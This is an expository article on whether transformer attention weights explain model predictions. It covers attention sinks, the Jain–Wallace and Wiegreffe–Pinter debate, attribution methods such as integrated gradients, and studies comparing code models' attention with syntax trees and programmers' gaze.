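Many heads put most of their weight on a token that carries little meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) gave such tokens their name. The sink is usually the first token. In a typical prompt for Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model, it received almost 80 per cent of the attention, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

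A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when no token matches its query. In that case, it can avoid changing the position much by giving most of its weight to a token with a short value vector. Barbero and colleagues show this in a head of the language model Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply and picks up its long value vector. Otherwise, it attends to the first token, whose value vector is the shortest. They argue that such sinks are useful because they limit how much the positions mix. When they removed the start-of-text marker, changing one word (such as "greatest" to "best") affected the other positions much more.

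The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it. A causal mask prevents it from receiving information from later tokens, so its vector is the same whatever follows. The token's content matters little. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) finds that a few entries in a sink's vector grow so large that normalisation erases most of what distinguishes one token from another.

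Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* that, across five models, the value vector at the sink was typically a tenth to a third as long as the others in the same head. If an ordinary value vector has length 1 and the sink's has length 0.1, a sink with a weight of 0.8 contributes 0.08, while a single ordinary token with the remaining 0.2 contributes 0.2. The sink's value vector also tended to point slightly away from the others.

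It is unclear whether an attention sink is entirely inert. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes it as a nearly fixed amount that the head adds regardless of the input. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work arguing that sinks carry global information that shapes the output. With a causal mask, the first token can't hold information about the rest of the prompt, so that argument could apply only to sinks at later positions or to information that is the same for every prompt.

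Sinks can also distort averages. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention declines with distance, averaged over all layers and heads. In a small Llama model, attention appeared more than three times as strong at a distance of 100 tokens as at a distance of five. The position 100 tokens back was the start of the text, so they excluded that distance from their analysis.

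Leaving the sink out of a map creates a different problem, because it can make a nearly inactive head look active. If a head gives the sink 0.96 and two other tokens 0.03 and 0.01, rescaling the last two weights to sum to 1 gives 0.75 and 0.25. The map then looks the same as that of a head that actually gave those two tokens 0.75 and 0.25.

### The routing of one head

For a given input, an attention weight is the exact factor by which one head in one layer multiplied the value vector at one position when updating another position. It therefore shows how that head routed information. A weight of 0.665 on "light" shows that the head drew on that position more heavily than on the others, but not what information the position held, how much it added to the output, or whether later layers used it.

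A weight close to zero means that the head took little directly from a position, unless the value vector there was very long. Information from that position may still have arrived through another head, or through a third position that picked it up in an earlier layer. Only the zeros of a causal mask rule out influence, because they apply to every head in every layer. A later token cannot affect the vector at an earlier position, just as a line outside a sound slice cannot affect the value being traced. In "light is red", we can tell from the mask alone that no information about "red" reaches the position of "is".

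## The argument over whether attention explains a decision

Attention weights record exactly how a head routed information, but people usually look at an attention map to find out which words led the model to its prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that the weights mostly don't show this. In the dispute their paper started, both sides experimented on the same kind of small model and agreed on more than their titles suggest.

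Jain and Wallace set two conditions for attention weights that faithfully explain a prediction. The weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Very different weights should also lead to a different prediction, because otherwise they would explain the original prediction just as well.

Most of their models were bidirectional LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a vector called the hidden state. A bidirectional LSTM reads in both directions, so the hidden state at each word can contain information about the whole text. One attention layer then gives each hidden state a weight and computes the weighted sum, which a final layer turns into a prediction. Each word has only one weight, so drawing the map doesn't require choosing a head or a layer.

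### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared the weights with two other scores. The gradient for a word measures how much the prediction would change if the word's input changed slightly. The leave-one-out score is the change in the prediction when the word is deleted. To compare the rankings, they used Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

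A text of five words has ten pairs of words. If attention and gradients rank seven pairs in the same order and three in the opposite order, Kendall's τ is 0.4. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

The table shows the average τ on some of their tasks, with ranges where it differed between classes. The last column is for a simpler network that processes each word separately before the attention layer.

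| Task | LSTM: gradients | LSTM: leave-one-out | Separate words: gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions that need two facts | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

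Attention agreed with gradients much better in the simpler network than in the LSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect this is because the LSTM mixes information from many words into each hidden state, while the attention map labels each state with a single word.

"Attention is not Explanation" acknowledges that neither gradients nor leave-one-out scores are a ground truth. Long texts also contain many irrelevant words, and their near-random order lowers Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was on average more than 0.2 higher than the agreement between attention and leave-one-out scores. Attention may still have picked out the few most important words correctly, which τ over a whole text would not reveal.

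### Replacing the weights

Jain and Wallace give the example of a negative film review that contains the phrase "what a waste of time". The model gave it a score of 0.01, where 1 is positive, and put most of the attention on "waste". They found other weights that put most of the attention on "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the original weights among the words changed the score by a median of only 0.006.

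They ran both tests on whole datasets. In the first, they shuffled each text's weights 100 times. Often the prediction hardly changed, even when the original map had put a large weight on a single word. In the second, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while the prediction moved by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights, α and β, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

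$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \alpha_t \ln\frac{\alpha_t}{m_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t \beta_t \ln\frac{\beta_t}{m_t}, \qquad m_t = \frac{\alpha_t + \beta_t}{2}$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two sets of attention weights is 0 when they are identical and ln 2, about 0.69, when they fall on entirely different words. For two words with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, swapping the weights gives a divergence of 0.37. For many texts, the search found weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum.

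The main exception was patients whom the model identified as diabetic. A few words in a hospital record strongly indicate diabetes, and moving attention away from those words changed the prediction. So the weights mattered when the evidence was concentrated in a few words.

Jain and Wallace also mention two complications. The attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the replacement weights on its own, and a prediction may have several correct explanations.

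### Erasing the most attended parts

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights rank the hidden states by their importance to the decision, regardless of which words those states represent, so any mixing of information between words in earlier layers doesn't count against the weights. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

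Suppose a network brakes when the weighted sum of these invented values is positive:

| Position | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 |
| C | 0.2 | −1 |

The sum is 0.05 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.45, so the car brakes. Without A, the other weights become 0.6 and 0.4, the sum is 0.8, and the car still brakes. Without B, the sum is about −0.21 and the car goes. The decision depends on B, although A has the largest weight.

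Serrano and Smith used four datasets of reviews and questions with five or ten classes. They first compared the effect of erasing the hidden state that received the most attention with that of erasing a randomly chosen one. Erasing the most attended state usually had the larger effect, as it should. But in the models that attend to whole sentences, erasing either one left the decision unchanged in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. This is surprising because these models typically divide their attention among ten or fewer sentences. It may be partly because several sentences in a text each contain enough evidence for the right class.

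They then erased states one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few erasures. They compared the order given by the attention weights with a random order and with the order given by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In the example above, the gradient order starts with B. The attention order usually needed fewer erasures than the random order but often needed more than the gradient order. In all 16 models that mixed words before the attention layer, the gradient order needed fewer erasures than the attention order in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse.

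Models in which an LSTM-like network read the whole text often kept their decision until most of the states had been removed. Models that combined each word only with its close neighbours changed their decision much sooner. In models that did not mix words, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients or better. This agrees with Jain and Wallace's results for words processed separately, and suggests that mixing before the attention layer causes much of the problem.

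### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) mostly accept the first part of Jain and Wallace's argument and call the correlation experiments convincing. According to the joint talk *Is "Attention = Explanation"?* (Jain and Wiegreffe, 2023), Wiegreffe and Pinter had objected in an earlier blog post that rank correlation is not always suitable and that the experiments lacked baselines. A τ of 0.37 is hard to judge without knowing how well two accepted measures agree. The comparison between gradients and leave-one-out scores provides such a baseline.

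Their main objection is that Jain and Wallace chose the replacement weights freely for each text while keeping the rest of the model fixed. An attention layer normally computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned together with the rest of the network. For a film review of average length, the search could adjust 179 weights to reproduce a single number, so its success is unsurprising. The result doesn't show that any trained network would produce such weights on all texts.

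Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that a decision can have more than one valid explanation. The driving policy, for instance, has two correct abductive explanations for braking, one based on the speed and the other on the red light. In the later talk, Jain and Wiegreffe recall that Jain agreed several causes can be valid but asked whether attention shows which one the model used.

### Four tests of the weights

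Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own and ran them on LSTM classifiers. The first replaces the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrains the model. If the model does just as well, the attention layer contributes little and its weights can't explain much. Equal weights lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01 on two sets of news texts, so Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded those datasets. On the other four, the decrease ranged from 0.009 for short film-review sentences to 0.069 for the diabetes dataset.

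The second test measures how much the attention weights vary by chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models from different random starting values. The weights were stable on the film-review sentences but varied widely for patients without diabetes, so it is less remarkable that Jain and Wallace found very different replacement weights for those patients. The variation doesn't clearly support attention as an explanation, though, because the weights of equally good models then explain the same prediction differently.

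In the third test, they trained a small network that processes each word separately and combines the words using weights from another model. If those weights identify informative words, they should help a network that has no context of its own. The table shows the small network's F1 scores. "Adversary" refers to weights from the fourth test.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
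|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped even more than those the small network learned itself, so they are not arbitrary. But the test shows only that the weighted words are useful to another model. The LSTM might have given high weights to informative words and still based its own decision on information it had mixed into other positions.

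The fourth test answers the objection about replacement weights directly. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with different attention. For each text, training minimised

$$\text{difference in predictions} - \lambda \times \text{difference in weights}$$

where a larger λ puts more emphasis on different weights. One set of parameters had to work for all texts, and the attention layer had to compute the weights itself.

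| Dataset | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversary | Average JSD between their weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.481 |
| Review sentences | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.514 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.405 |

Trained models with substantially different weights can be equally accurate. With a larger λ, the divergence on film reviews reached 0.615, close to the maximum, and F1 was still 0.905. For diabetes, F1 fell to 0.690 at a divergence of 0.646, worse than with equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace exaggerated how easily the weights can be manipulated, but they agree that the results should worry anyone who expects attention to give one true explanation.

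The adversary's weights mostly did badly in the third test, as the earlier table shows. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that attention learns something meaningful about the words during ordinary training. However, the adversary predicted as accurately as the ordinary model, so weights that do badly in a network without context can still work well inside an LSTM. This makes it hard to tell from accuracy alone which words a model relied on.

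The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training adversaries for question answering and for judging whether one sentence implies another did not produce different attention weights. Such weights could still exist, but the finding for binary classifiers may not hold for tasks that depend more heavily on attention.

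### The case for attribution methods

Most of the papers on both sides aim to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, ask why anyone should use attention for this. Attribution methods are designed for it and usually cover the whole computation from input to output, while an attention weight covers only one step. Bastings and Filippova also report that researchers have trained models whose attention maps conceal what the models rely on.

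How sensitive a prediction is to an input differs from how much the input contributed to it. A gradient measures sensitivity. In the driving policy, the margin falls by 2 for each unit of speed, so its gradient with respect to speed is −2 at any speed. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates the contribution, which is −16 at a speed of 8 and zero for a parked car. The parked car's margin is just as sensitive to speed, but its speed has not reduced the margin.

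Gradients can also miss an important input when its effect has levelled off. Suppose a network's output rises with an input x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, although the output would be zero without the input. Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline b to the actual input:

$$\text{contribution}_i = (x_i - b_i) \times \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\!\left(b + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-b)\right)$$

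where f is the output and m is the number of steps. With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and the contribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

Other attribution methods delete each word in turn or pass the output score backwards through the layers by fixed rules. Attention has little practical advantage over them. It requires one forward pass, while a gradient requires one forward and one backward pass, and common software can compute the gradient in a single line of code.

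This is a strong argument against using attention by default, but it doesn't show that any particular attribution is faithful. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that deleting words creates unusual inputs and that some attribution methods are unreliable. Integrated gradients also depend on the baseline, much as deletion tests depend on the replacement value. A separate score for each word can't describe how the words worked together. Bastings and Filippova also accept that attention may suit other users and goals, and they cite a study in which attention trained with human supervision helped people finish a task faster.

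### A mathematical comparison

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, note that both sides of the dispute relied on experiments. They instead study a model small enough for exact formulas. It has one layer with K attention heads, whose outputs go straight to a linear classifier. Written out by token, its output is

$$f = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{t} \alpha_t^{(i)} \left(w^{(i)} \cdot v_t^{(i)}\right)$$

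where α is the weight that head i gives to token t, v is the token's value vector, and w contains the classifier's coefficients for that head. A positive total means a positive review.

An attention map shows α but leaves out the factor in brackets, which determines how strongly the token counts and in which direction. Suppose that in a single head, "popular" has a weight of 0.5 and a factor of 0.4, and "questionable" has a weight of 0.3 and a factor of −3. "Popular" adds 0.2 to the output and "questionable" subtracts 0.9, so the review counts as negative. The map would highlight "popular" most strongly and not show that "questionable" counted against the film.

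In Lopardo and colleagues' example, every method they tried gave "questionable" a high score. Only gradient times input and LIME marked its contribution as negative, and both versions of the attention map ranked "popular" first. Changing a word also changes its key, and therefore the weights of all the other words in the head. Gradients and deletion tests can include this effect, which a map of the original weights can't show.

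They conclude that attribution methods, despite their flaws, capture more useful information than the weights alone. Multiplying each weight by the factor in brackets would correct much of the map for their model, because that model has no feed-forward network or later layers. In a full transformer, later layers can amplify a head's contribution, cancel it or leave it unused.

Eggen and colleagues use attention as part of an attribution method for such models. They multiply each weight by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight, set negative gradients to zero, and average the products over all heads and layers. A large weight therefore gets a low score if increasing it slightly would not raise the output. But setting negative gradients to zero discards evidence against the prediction, and "questionable" was important in the film review because it was evidence of that kind.

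### From small classifiers to language models

Jain and Wiegreffe list several ways in which transformers differ from the models of 2019. An LSTM classifier produces one set of attention weights per prediction. A LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters has 40 layers of 40 heads, so it produces about 160,000 sets for a text of 100 tokens.

The problem of mixed information also applies to transformers, where positions hold information from several tokens. Serrano and Smith's results suggest that an attention weight in a late layer is therefore a poor guide to the importance of the word at that position.

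The finding that a model can do without its attention weights doesn't carry over easily to transformers. An LSTM has already passed information between words before its attention layer, so giving every word equal weight may do little harm. In a transformer, attention is the only way information passes between positions. Bastings and Filippova describe an experiment in which equal weights substantially reduced the quality of machine translation, while random weights had little effect on text classification. However, some individual transformer heads contribute so little that researchers can remove them without much loss.

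The tests also have to change when a model writes text. Serrano and Smith could check whether a model's decision switched among five or ten classes. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, and almost any disturbance may switch it from one suitable word to another. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the probabilities change and compare that with the effect of an equally large disturbance elsewhere.

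Jain and Wiegreffe think attention is no longer very useful for explaining individual predictions but is still important for studying the general mechanisms of transformers, such as how a head copies earlier text.

### Raising attention to function words

In 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested whether increasing attention to particular tokens changes what a language model does. They chose function words and punctuation because these seem to help a model carry context through a sentence. They added a constant δ to the attention score of every such token before the softmax, in all heads and layers. With δ = 2, the weight of a function word grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, relative to a content word.

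Average attention to function words rose much less than this, by 16 to 24 per cent, partly because they all received the same boost and the weights had to add up to 1. Predictions mostly stayed as good as before. GPT-2 and a Llama model with about a billion parameters showed no effect. In OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances roughly cancelled out, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model seemed to get worse.

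The function words themselves did affect predictions. In OPT-1.3B, at 16 of 21 distances, replacing prepositions lowered the probability of the correct word more than replacing other words did. Inserting commas at clause boundaries improved later predictions. Dangal and Shakya conclude that function words contribute through the information the model stores at their positions, and that how much attention they receive matters little.

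The evidence for this is limited. The largest model has 3.2 billion parameters, and the researchers tested the two Llama models with only two random seeds each. They confirmed the rise in attention at a distance of five tokens, but looked for changes in behaviour at 40 to 90 tokens. The intervention also changed every head in the same way. If three heads depend on function words and hundreds of others don't, a uniform boost may help the three and disturb the rest. The result is good evidence against treating average attention as a measure of importance, but it provides little evidence about the weights of a particular head.

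### Programs in place of attention heads

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, tested explanations of individual attention heads by putting the explanations into the model. They recorded a head's attention on simple stories, gave Claude Sonnet 4 a summary of the strongest weights, and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the weights from the text alone. A program might send each token's attention to the first token or to the most recent noun.

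They scored a program by the overlap between its weights Â and the real weights A:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j} \max(A_{ij}, \hat{A}_{ij})}$$

If a head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the program predicts 0.5 for each, the score is (0.5 + 0.3) / (0.7 + 0.5), or about 0.67. The best programs averaged 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for a Llama model with three billion parameters.

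Hayes and colleagues then replaced the attention weights of some heads with those computed by the programs, starting with the heads that the programs matched best. They replaced only the attention weights, so each head still used its own learned values. With 25 per cent of heads replaced, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, rose by as little as 16 per cent. This test used the same collection of stories from which they had derived the programs.

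They made two comparisons to check that the programs mattered. First, they replaced heads with programs from the wrong category, such as using a program that follows grammar for a head that attends to the first token. This raised perplexity by more than 1,000 per cent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads. Second, they set the heads' contributions to zero. This did less damage than the mismatched programs but, in GPT-2 and the larger Llama model, more than the matching programs at every level they tested.

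The mismatched programs show how much attention patterns can matter in a language model. Jain and Wallace could often shuffle all of a classifier's attention weights without affecting its answer, but a wrong pattern in a small share of heads ruined the language models' predictions. The measures differ, since predicting every next word is more demanding than choosing between two classes. Even so, the classifier results are a poor guide to how language models behave.

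The 25 per cent figure overstates how much the programs explain. For 95.8 per cent of GPT-2's heads and 99.9 per cent of TinyLlama's, the best program was one the language model had written for a different head. A good match therefore shows that some program in a large library behaves like the head, but not that the language model correctly described the head it was shown. The program may still describe the head well, since many heads behave alike.

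The first heads replaced may have been doing very little. For about the first quarter of TinyLlama's heads, replacing them with programs was no better than zeroing them. Hayes and colleagues suspect that many of these heads were attention sinks, which a program can imitate by sending all attention to the first token. On multiple-choice questions, programs and zeroing also gave nearly the same results for the first half of GPT-2's heads and the first third of TinyLlama's.

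### When a weight counts as evidence

Jain and Wiegreffe now agree that attention in LSTMs can give faithful explanations under certain conditions, and that no single answer covers all models and tasks. Suppose a transformer driving a car brakes at a red light, and one of its attention heads gives the light a weight of 0.8. The experiments suggest what to check before citing this weight as evidence that the car braked because of the light.

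The head has to affect the decision. If the car brakes just as firmly when the head's weights are made equal or its output is set to zero, the 0.8 explains nothing, although other heads may have compensated. The position also has to contain information about the light at that layer, and the head's contribution has to push towards braking. This is easiest to establish when earlier layers have mixed little information between positions, as in the networks that process words separately. Training can also help, and Bastings and Filippova describe a method that makes an LSTM's hidden states less alike, after which erasing the most attended states changes decisions more easily.

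The most direct check is to move the attention weight off the red light and see whether the car stops braking. This should have a larger effect than moving the same amount of weight off a random position, and the new weights should be ones the model could produce. Changing the light to green in the input ensures that the weights are realistic, because the model computes them itself. If the car then goes, the light affected the decision, but not necessarily through this head. To test that, a researcher can keep the light red and replace only this head's weights and values with those it had under the green light.

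If the car then goes as well, the weight belongs to a route that affected this decision. Other routes may also have mattered, and another model trained on the same data may use a different one. By this point, most of the evidence comes from the interventions. The map was useful for choosing which of the many heads and positions to test first.

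## Attention maps in models of code

Researchers can compare a code model's attention weights with a program's exact structure, because the language's grammar determines how tokens combine and the dependences between statements determine which ones can affect a result. An attention map of a film review is hard to check in this way, because nobody can say exactly which words determine the review's meaning. Researchers have also compared code models' attention weights with what programmers look at, and have used the weights to predict whether generated code is wrong.

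### Agreement with the syntax tree

A syntax tree shows how the tokens of a program combine into larger units. Line 5 of the driving policy is `margin = margin - 5`. In its tree, the second `margin`, the minus sign and the `5` are children of a subtraction. The first `margin`, the equals sign and the subtraction are children of the assignment.

Wan and colleagues measured how closely attention follows such trees in CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model whose training also includes data flow. Saad and Sharma later applied the same measure, which counts two tokens as related if they have the same parent in the tree. The agreement of an attention head is then

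$$p = \frac{\text{related pairs with a weight above } \theta}{\text{all pairs with a weight above } \theta}$$

where earlier studies set the threshold θ to 0.3. If a head has 200 weights above 0.3 and 110 of them connect tokens with the same parent, its agreement is 55 per cent.

Saad and Sharma computed this for CodeBERT on 5,000 Python functions, using both the raw weights and the norm-scaled values, which also account for vector length. The table gives the agreement of the best of the 12 heads in some layers.

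| Layer | Raw weights (%) | Norm-scaled values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 63.9 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 48.1 |

The norm-scaled values matched the syntax better in most layers, often by a wide margin, though the paper gives two contradictory pairs of figures for layer 10. One likely reason is that CodeBERT, like BERT, gives a lot of attention to marker tokens that contribute little to the output. These markers are not in the syntax tree, and scaling by the norm reduces their share.

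The comparison isn't entirely even. Saad and Sharma rescaled the norm-scaled values to between 0 and 1, so a fixed threshold may select far fewer pairs from them than from the raw weights. Those few pairs could agree better with the syntax just because they are the strongest.

### Why a match does not show that the model uses syntax

Tokens with the same parent are usually close together, so a head can score well without any information about syntax. Suppose a head always attends to the preceding token. On line 5, it connects the equals sign to the first "margin", the second "margin" to the equals sign, the minus sign to the second "margin", and the 5 to the minus sign. Three of these four pairs have the same parent, so the head scores 75 per cent. A high score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of a head that follows distance alone.

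The measure can also penalise useful attention. Line 6 tests the margin that line 5 may have changed, so a model that predicts the car's action should connect the two lines. This connection is a data dependence, which the syntax tree does not contain. The two occurrences of "margin" have different parents in the tree, so a strong attention weight between them lowers the score.

As with attention in general, a head that follows the syntax perfectly might not affect the model's answer. A researcher could conveniently test this in code by changing line 5 to `spare = margin - 5`, which removes the dependence between lines 5 and 6 but leaves almost all the text unchanged. If the head tracks data flow, its weight from line 6 to line 5 should fall. If the model uses the head, replacing the head's new output with its old one should move the prediction back towards the original.

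A study of token types shows that little can be inferred from attention weights alone. Haji Mohammadkhani, Tantithamthavorn and Hemmati (2022), in *Explaining Transformer-based Code Models*, trained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT to describe functions, repair them and translate them from Java to C#. They added up the attention that each kind of input token received while the model wrote its output. Models that described code attended most to the function's name and inputs, and models that translated code attended most to syntax tokens. GraphCodeBERT attended more than CodeBERT to structural tokens, such as keywords and calls.

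The researchers conclude that the models mostly learn what they are supposed to. But more attention to structure was not reliably associated with better results. GraphCodeBERT was much worse than CodeBERT at describing code, with BLEU scores of 5.3 for Java and 4.2 for Python, against about 18 and 19. On repair and translation, the two models scored within a point of each other.

Their charts also show attention per token, which is each category's total attention divided by its number of tokens. In the Java descriptions, function names accounted for 12,991 tokens, and the category that consists mostly of punctuation, brackets and constants accounted for 446,419. If each function-name token received ten times as much attention as each token in the other category, a per-token chart would show names far ahead, even though the other category would receive more than three times as much attention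 in total.

### Comparisons with programmers

People often judge an attention map by whether it highlights the code a programmer would have looked at. Several studies have tested how often model attention matches programmers' attention, with conflicting results.

In an early study, Paltenghi and Pradel compared models' attention with that of developers, who summarised code that was blurred except where they pointed the mouse. *Follow-up Attention* (Paltenghi, Pandita and colleagues, 2022) reports that the study found a strong correlation between developers' attention and copy attention, the weights by which a network chooses which input token to copy into its output. *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?* (Li, McMillan and colleagues, 2024) reports that ordinary self-attention matched developers' attention poorly in the same study. These accounts are compatible, since copy attention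 directly determines a word of the output, while a self-attention weight is an intermediate step in a longer computation.

Blurring may change how people read, so Paltenghi and colleagues used an eye tracker in an ordinary code editor. They recorded 92 sessions in which 25 developers answered questions about programs, such as whether two threads could block each other forever. They gave three language models the same programs and questions. The attention of the largest model, CodeGen, with 16 billion parameters, correlated most strongly with the developers' gaze, but the correlation was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation.

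The researchers also used CodeGen's attention weights to predict which line a developer would look at next. Their best method was right 47 per cent of the time, compared with 42.3 per cent for a baseline that used other developers' sessions. The gain is modest and may be slightly inflated, because they compared ten ways of processing the weights. The method could still be useful in a code editor, since a tool that suggests where to look next doesn't have to explain the model.

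Li and colleagues found no such relation between model focus and programmers' gaze. They took eye-tracking data from 27 programmers summarising Java methods. For 68 of these methods, they measured the focus of six models with SHAP, which hides combinations of tokens and records how the output changes. For any pairing of model and gaze measure, at most 22 per cent of the methods showed a statistically significant correlation. Even among those, the average ranged from about zero to −0.33, and individual correlations were often near 0.5 or −0.5. Correlations between the models were much higher, averaging 0.55 to 0.76. The models relied more than people did on comments, literals and return values, and less on calls to other methods.

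In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied code generation and did not measure gaze. Two experienced programmers marked the words they considered essential in 1,138 short task descriptions, about seven words out of 30 in each. The researchers then computed the focus of six models in up to 12 ways and compared the top-ranked words with the marked ones.

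### The effect of the measure

Kou and colleagues' data show how much the result depends on the method used to compute the model's focus. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the five top-ranked tokens in three of their models. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means agreement below chance.

| How the model's focus was computed | CodeGen | CodeParrot | GPT-J |
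|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in the first layer | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Attention in the last layer | 0.07 | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| Gradient times input | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| SHAP | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Replacing words with BERT's guesses | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The attention and gradient scores in the table cover the steps at which the model was generating code. GPT-J's agreement with programmers can be better or worse than chance depending on the method, even though every row uses the same model and the same marked words. Researchers who used only first-layer attention would conclude that GPT-J doesn't rely on the words programmers consider important, while those who measured the effect of replacing words would conclude that it relies on some of them.

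SHAP and word replacement also give nearly the same score for all three models, which suggests that these scores depend more on the method than on the model. Word replacement uses BERT to predict a hidden word, then has the code model write its program again with the prediction in place. If BERT predicts the original word, nothing changes and the word counts as unimportant. BERT can often predict words such as "the" and "of", but rarely a particular number or property. The method therefore tends to rate informative words as more important whichever code model is being tested, and programmers mark those words too.

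The findings contradict each other less than they seem to, because the studies used different tasks and different human data, as well as different ways of computing the models' focus. Marking a word as essential is a deliberate judgement, whereas people may look at a line for a long time because it is confusing. Li and colleagues describe the length and number of fixations as signs of mental effort.

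### Resemblance and faithfulness

Even an exact match with a programmer's attention would show only that a map is plausible, not that it is faithful. The available data also don't suggest that models perform better when their attention is closer to programmers'. CodeParrot had the highest agreement in Kou and colleagues' results, an alpha of 0.48 for last-layer attention while it read the task, but it solved only 3.6 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 67 per cent, with an alpha of only 0.04 for the top five tokens on the replacement test. Kou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reason differently from people. A simpler possibility is that a capable model often writes the same program after one word of the description has changed, so no single word appears important.

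Li and colleagues had an expert rate the models' summaries, and found no significant relation between the ratings and how closely a model's focus matched the programmers' gaze. This is weak evidence, because they included only methods for which focus and gaze were significantly correlated, at most about 90 of 408 combinations of model and method. When they showed GPT-3.5 two human summaries as examples, its own summaries became more like the human ones, but its focus did not become more like the programmers' gaze.

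Kou and colleagues found in a user study that people's impressions of highlighted words can differ even from other people's markings. They showed 22 students task descriptions with ten words highlighted using SHAP, gradients or the model's attention. The students rated the SHAP highlights as closest to their own attention (5.13 out of 7, against 4.59 for gradients and 3.62 for the model's attention). But for the same model and number of words, SHAP had agreed less well than gradients with the programmers' markings (an alpha of 0.17 against 0.31). Fourteen of the 22 students still did not trust the model after seeing the highlights.

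### Missing attention as an explanation of errors

A model may write an incorrect program because it does not focus on an important word in the prompt. Kou and colleagues examined 211 incorrect programs generated by CodeGen and GPT-4 and report that the models' focus could explain 27 per cent of the errors. One task was to write a function that matches an "a" followed by zero or more "b"s. CodeGen's function looked for "ab" instead, and the words "followed by zero or more" were not among those the model had focused on most.

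This figure comes from the replacement method, not from attention weights. That makes it stronger evidence in one respect, since the method involves changing the input and observing the output. However, in 25 of the 57 explained errors, the model focused on the right word but misunderstood it. When asked for the nth Bell number, for example, CodeGen focused on "bell" but computed a factorial. Missing attention accounts for the other 32 errors, or 15 per cent of the total.

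The researchers did not run the same analysis on correct programs, so it is unclear how many of the 32 errors the missing words explain. A typical description has seven important words and the list of top-ranked words is short, so some important word will often be missing from the list even when the program is right. The explanations also fitted 31 per cent of CodeGen's errors but 8 per cent of GPT-4's.

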